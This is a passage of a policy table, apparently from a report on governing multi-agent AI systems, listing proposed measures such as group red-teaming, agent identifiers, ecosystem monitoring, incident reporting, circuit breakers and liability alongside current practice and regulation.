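| Interaction evaluations | Attacking groups of agents to find weaknesses (Singapore Consensus) | OpenAI tests whether isolated agents can make contact; Solomon advises Australian organisations to evaluate agents together | EU rules on how high-risk systems interact, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Shared testing between companies | Testbeds under the $10 million funding call | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, one at a time | None known |
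| Agent identifiers | Systems to identify and authenticate agents (Singapore Consensus) | NIST's ten principles; traceable identity in Singapore's companion report | None known |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Detecting coordinated misuse by deployed agents (Singapore Consensus) | OpenAI monitors its own frontier models in most settings | None known across companies |
| Disclosure of dependencies and interactions | Mapping multi-agent systems (DRCF) | Some developers name the models and protocols that their agents use | EU rules on how high-risk systems interact, from December 2027 at the earliest |
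| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious cyber incidents that involve AI (Singapore Consensus) | California's emergency office accepts reports from the public | Separate company reports in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Circuit breakers | Halts that work across platforms (Gradient Institute researchers) | OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | Stock exchanges only |
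| Liability | How existing legal doctrines apply to agents (Gradient Institute researchers) | None known | Existing law in the UK (DRCF); California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy; EU product liability for products sold after 9 December 2026 |
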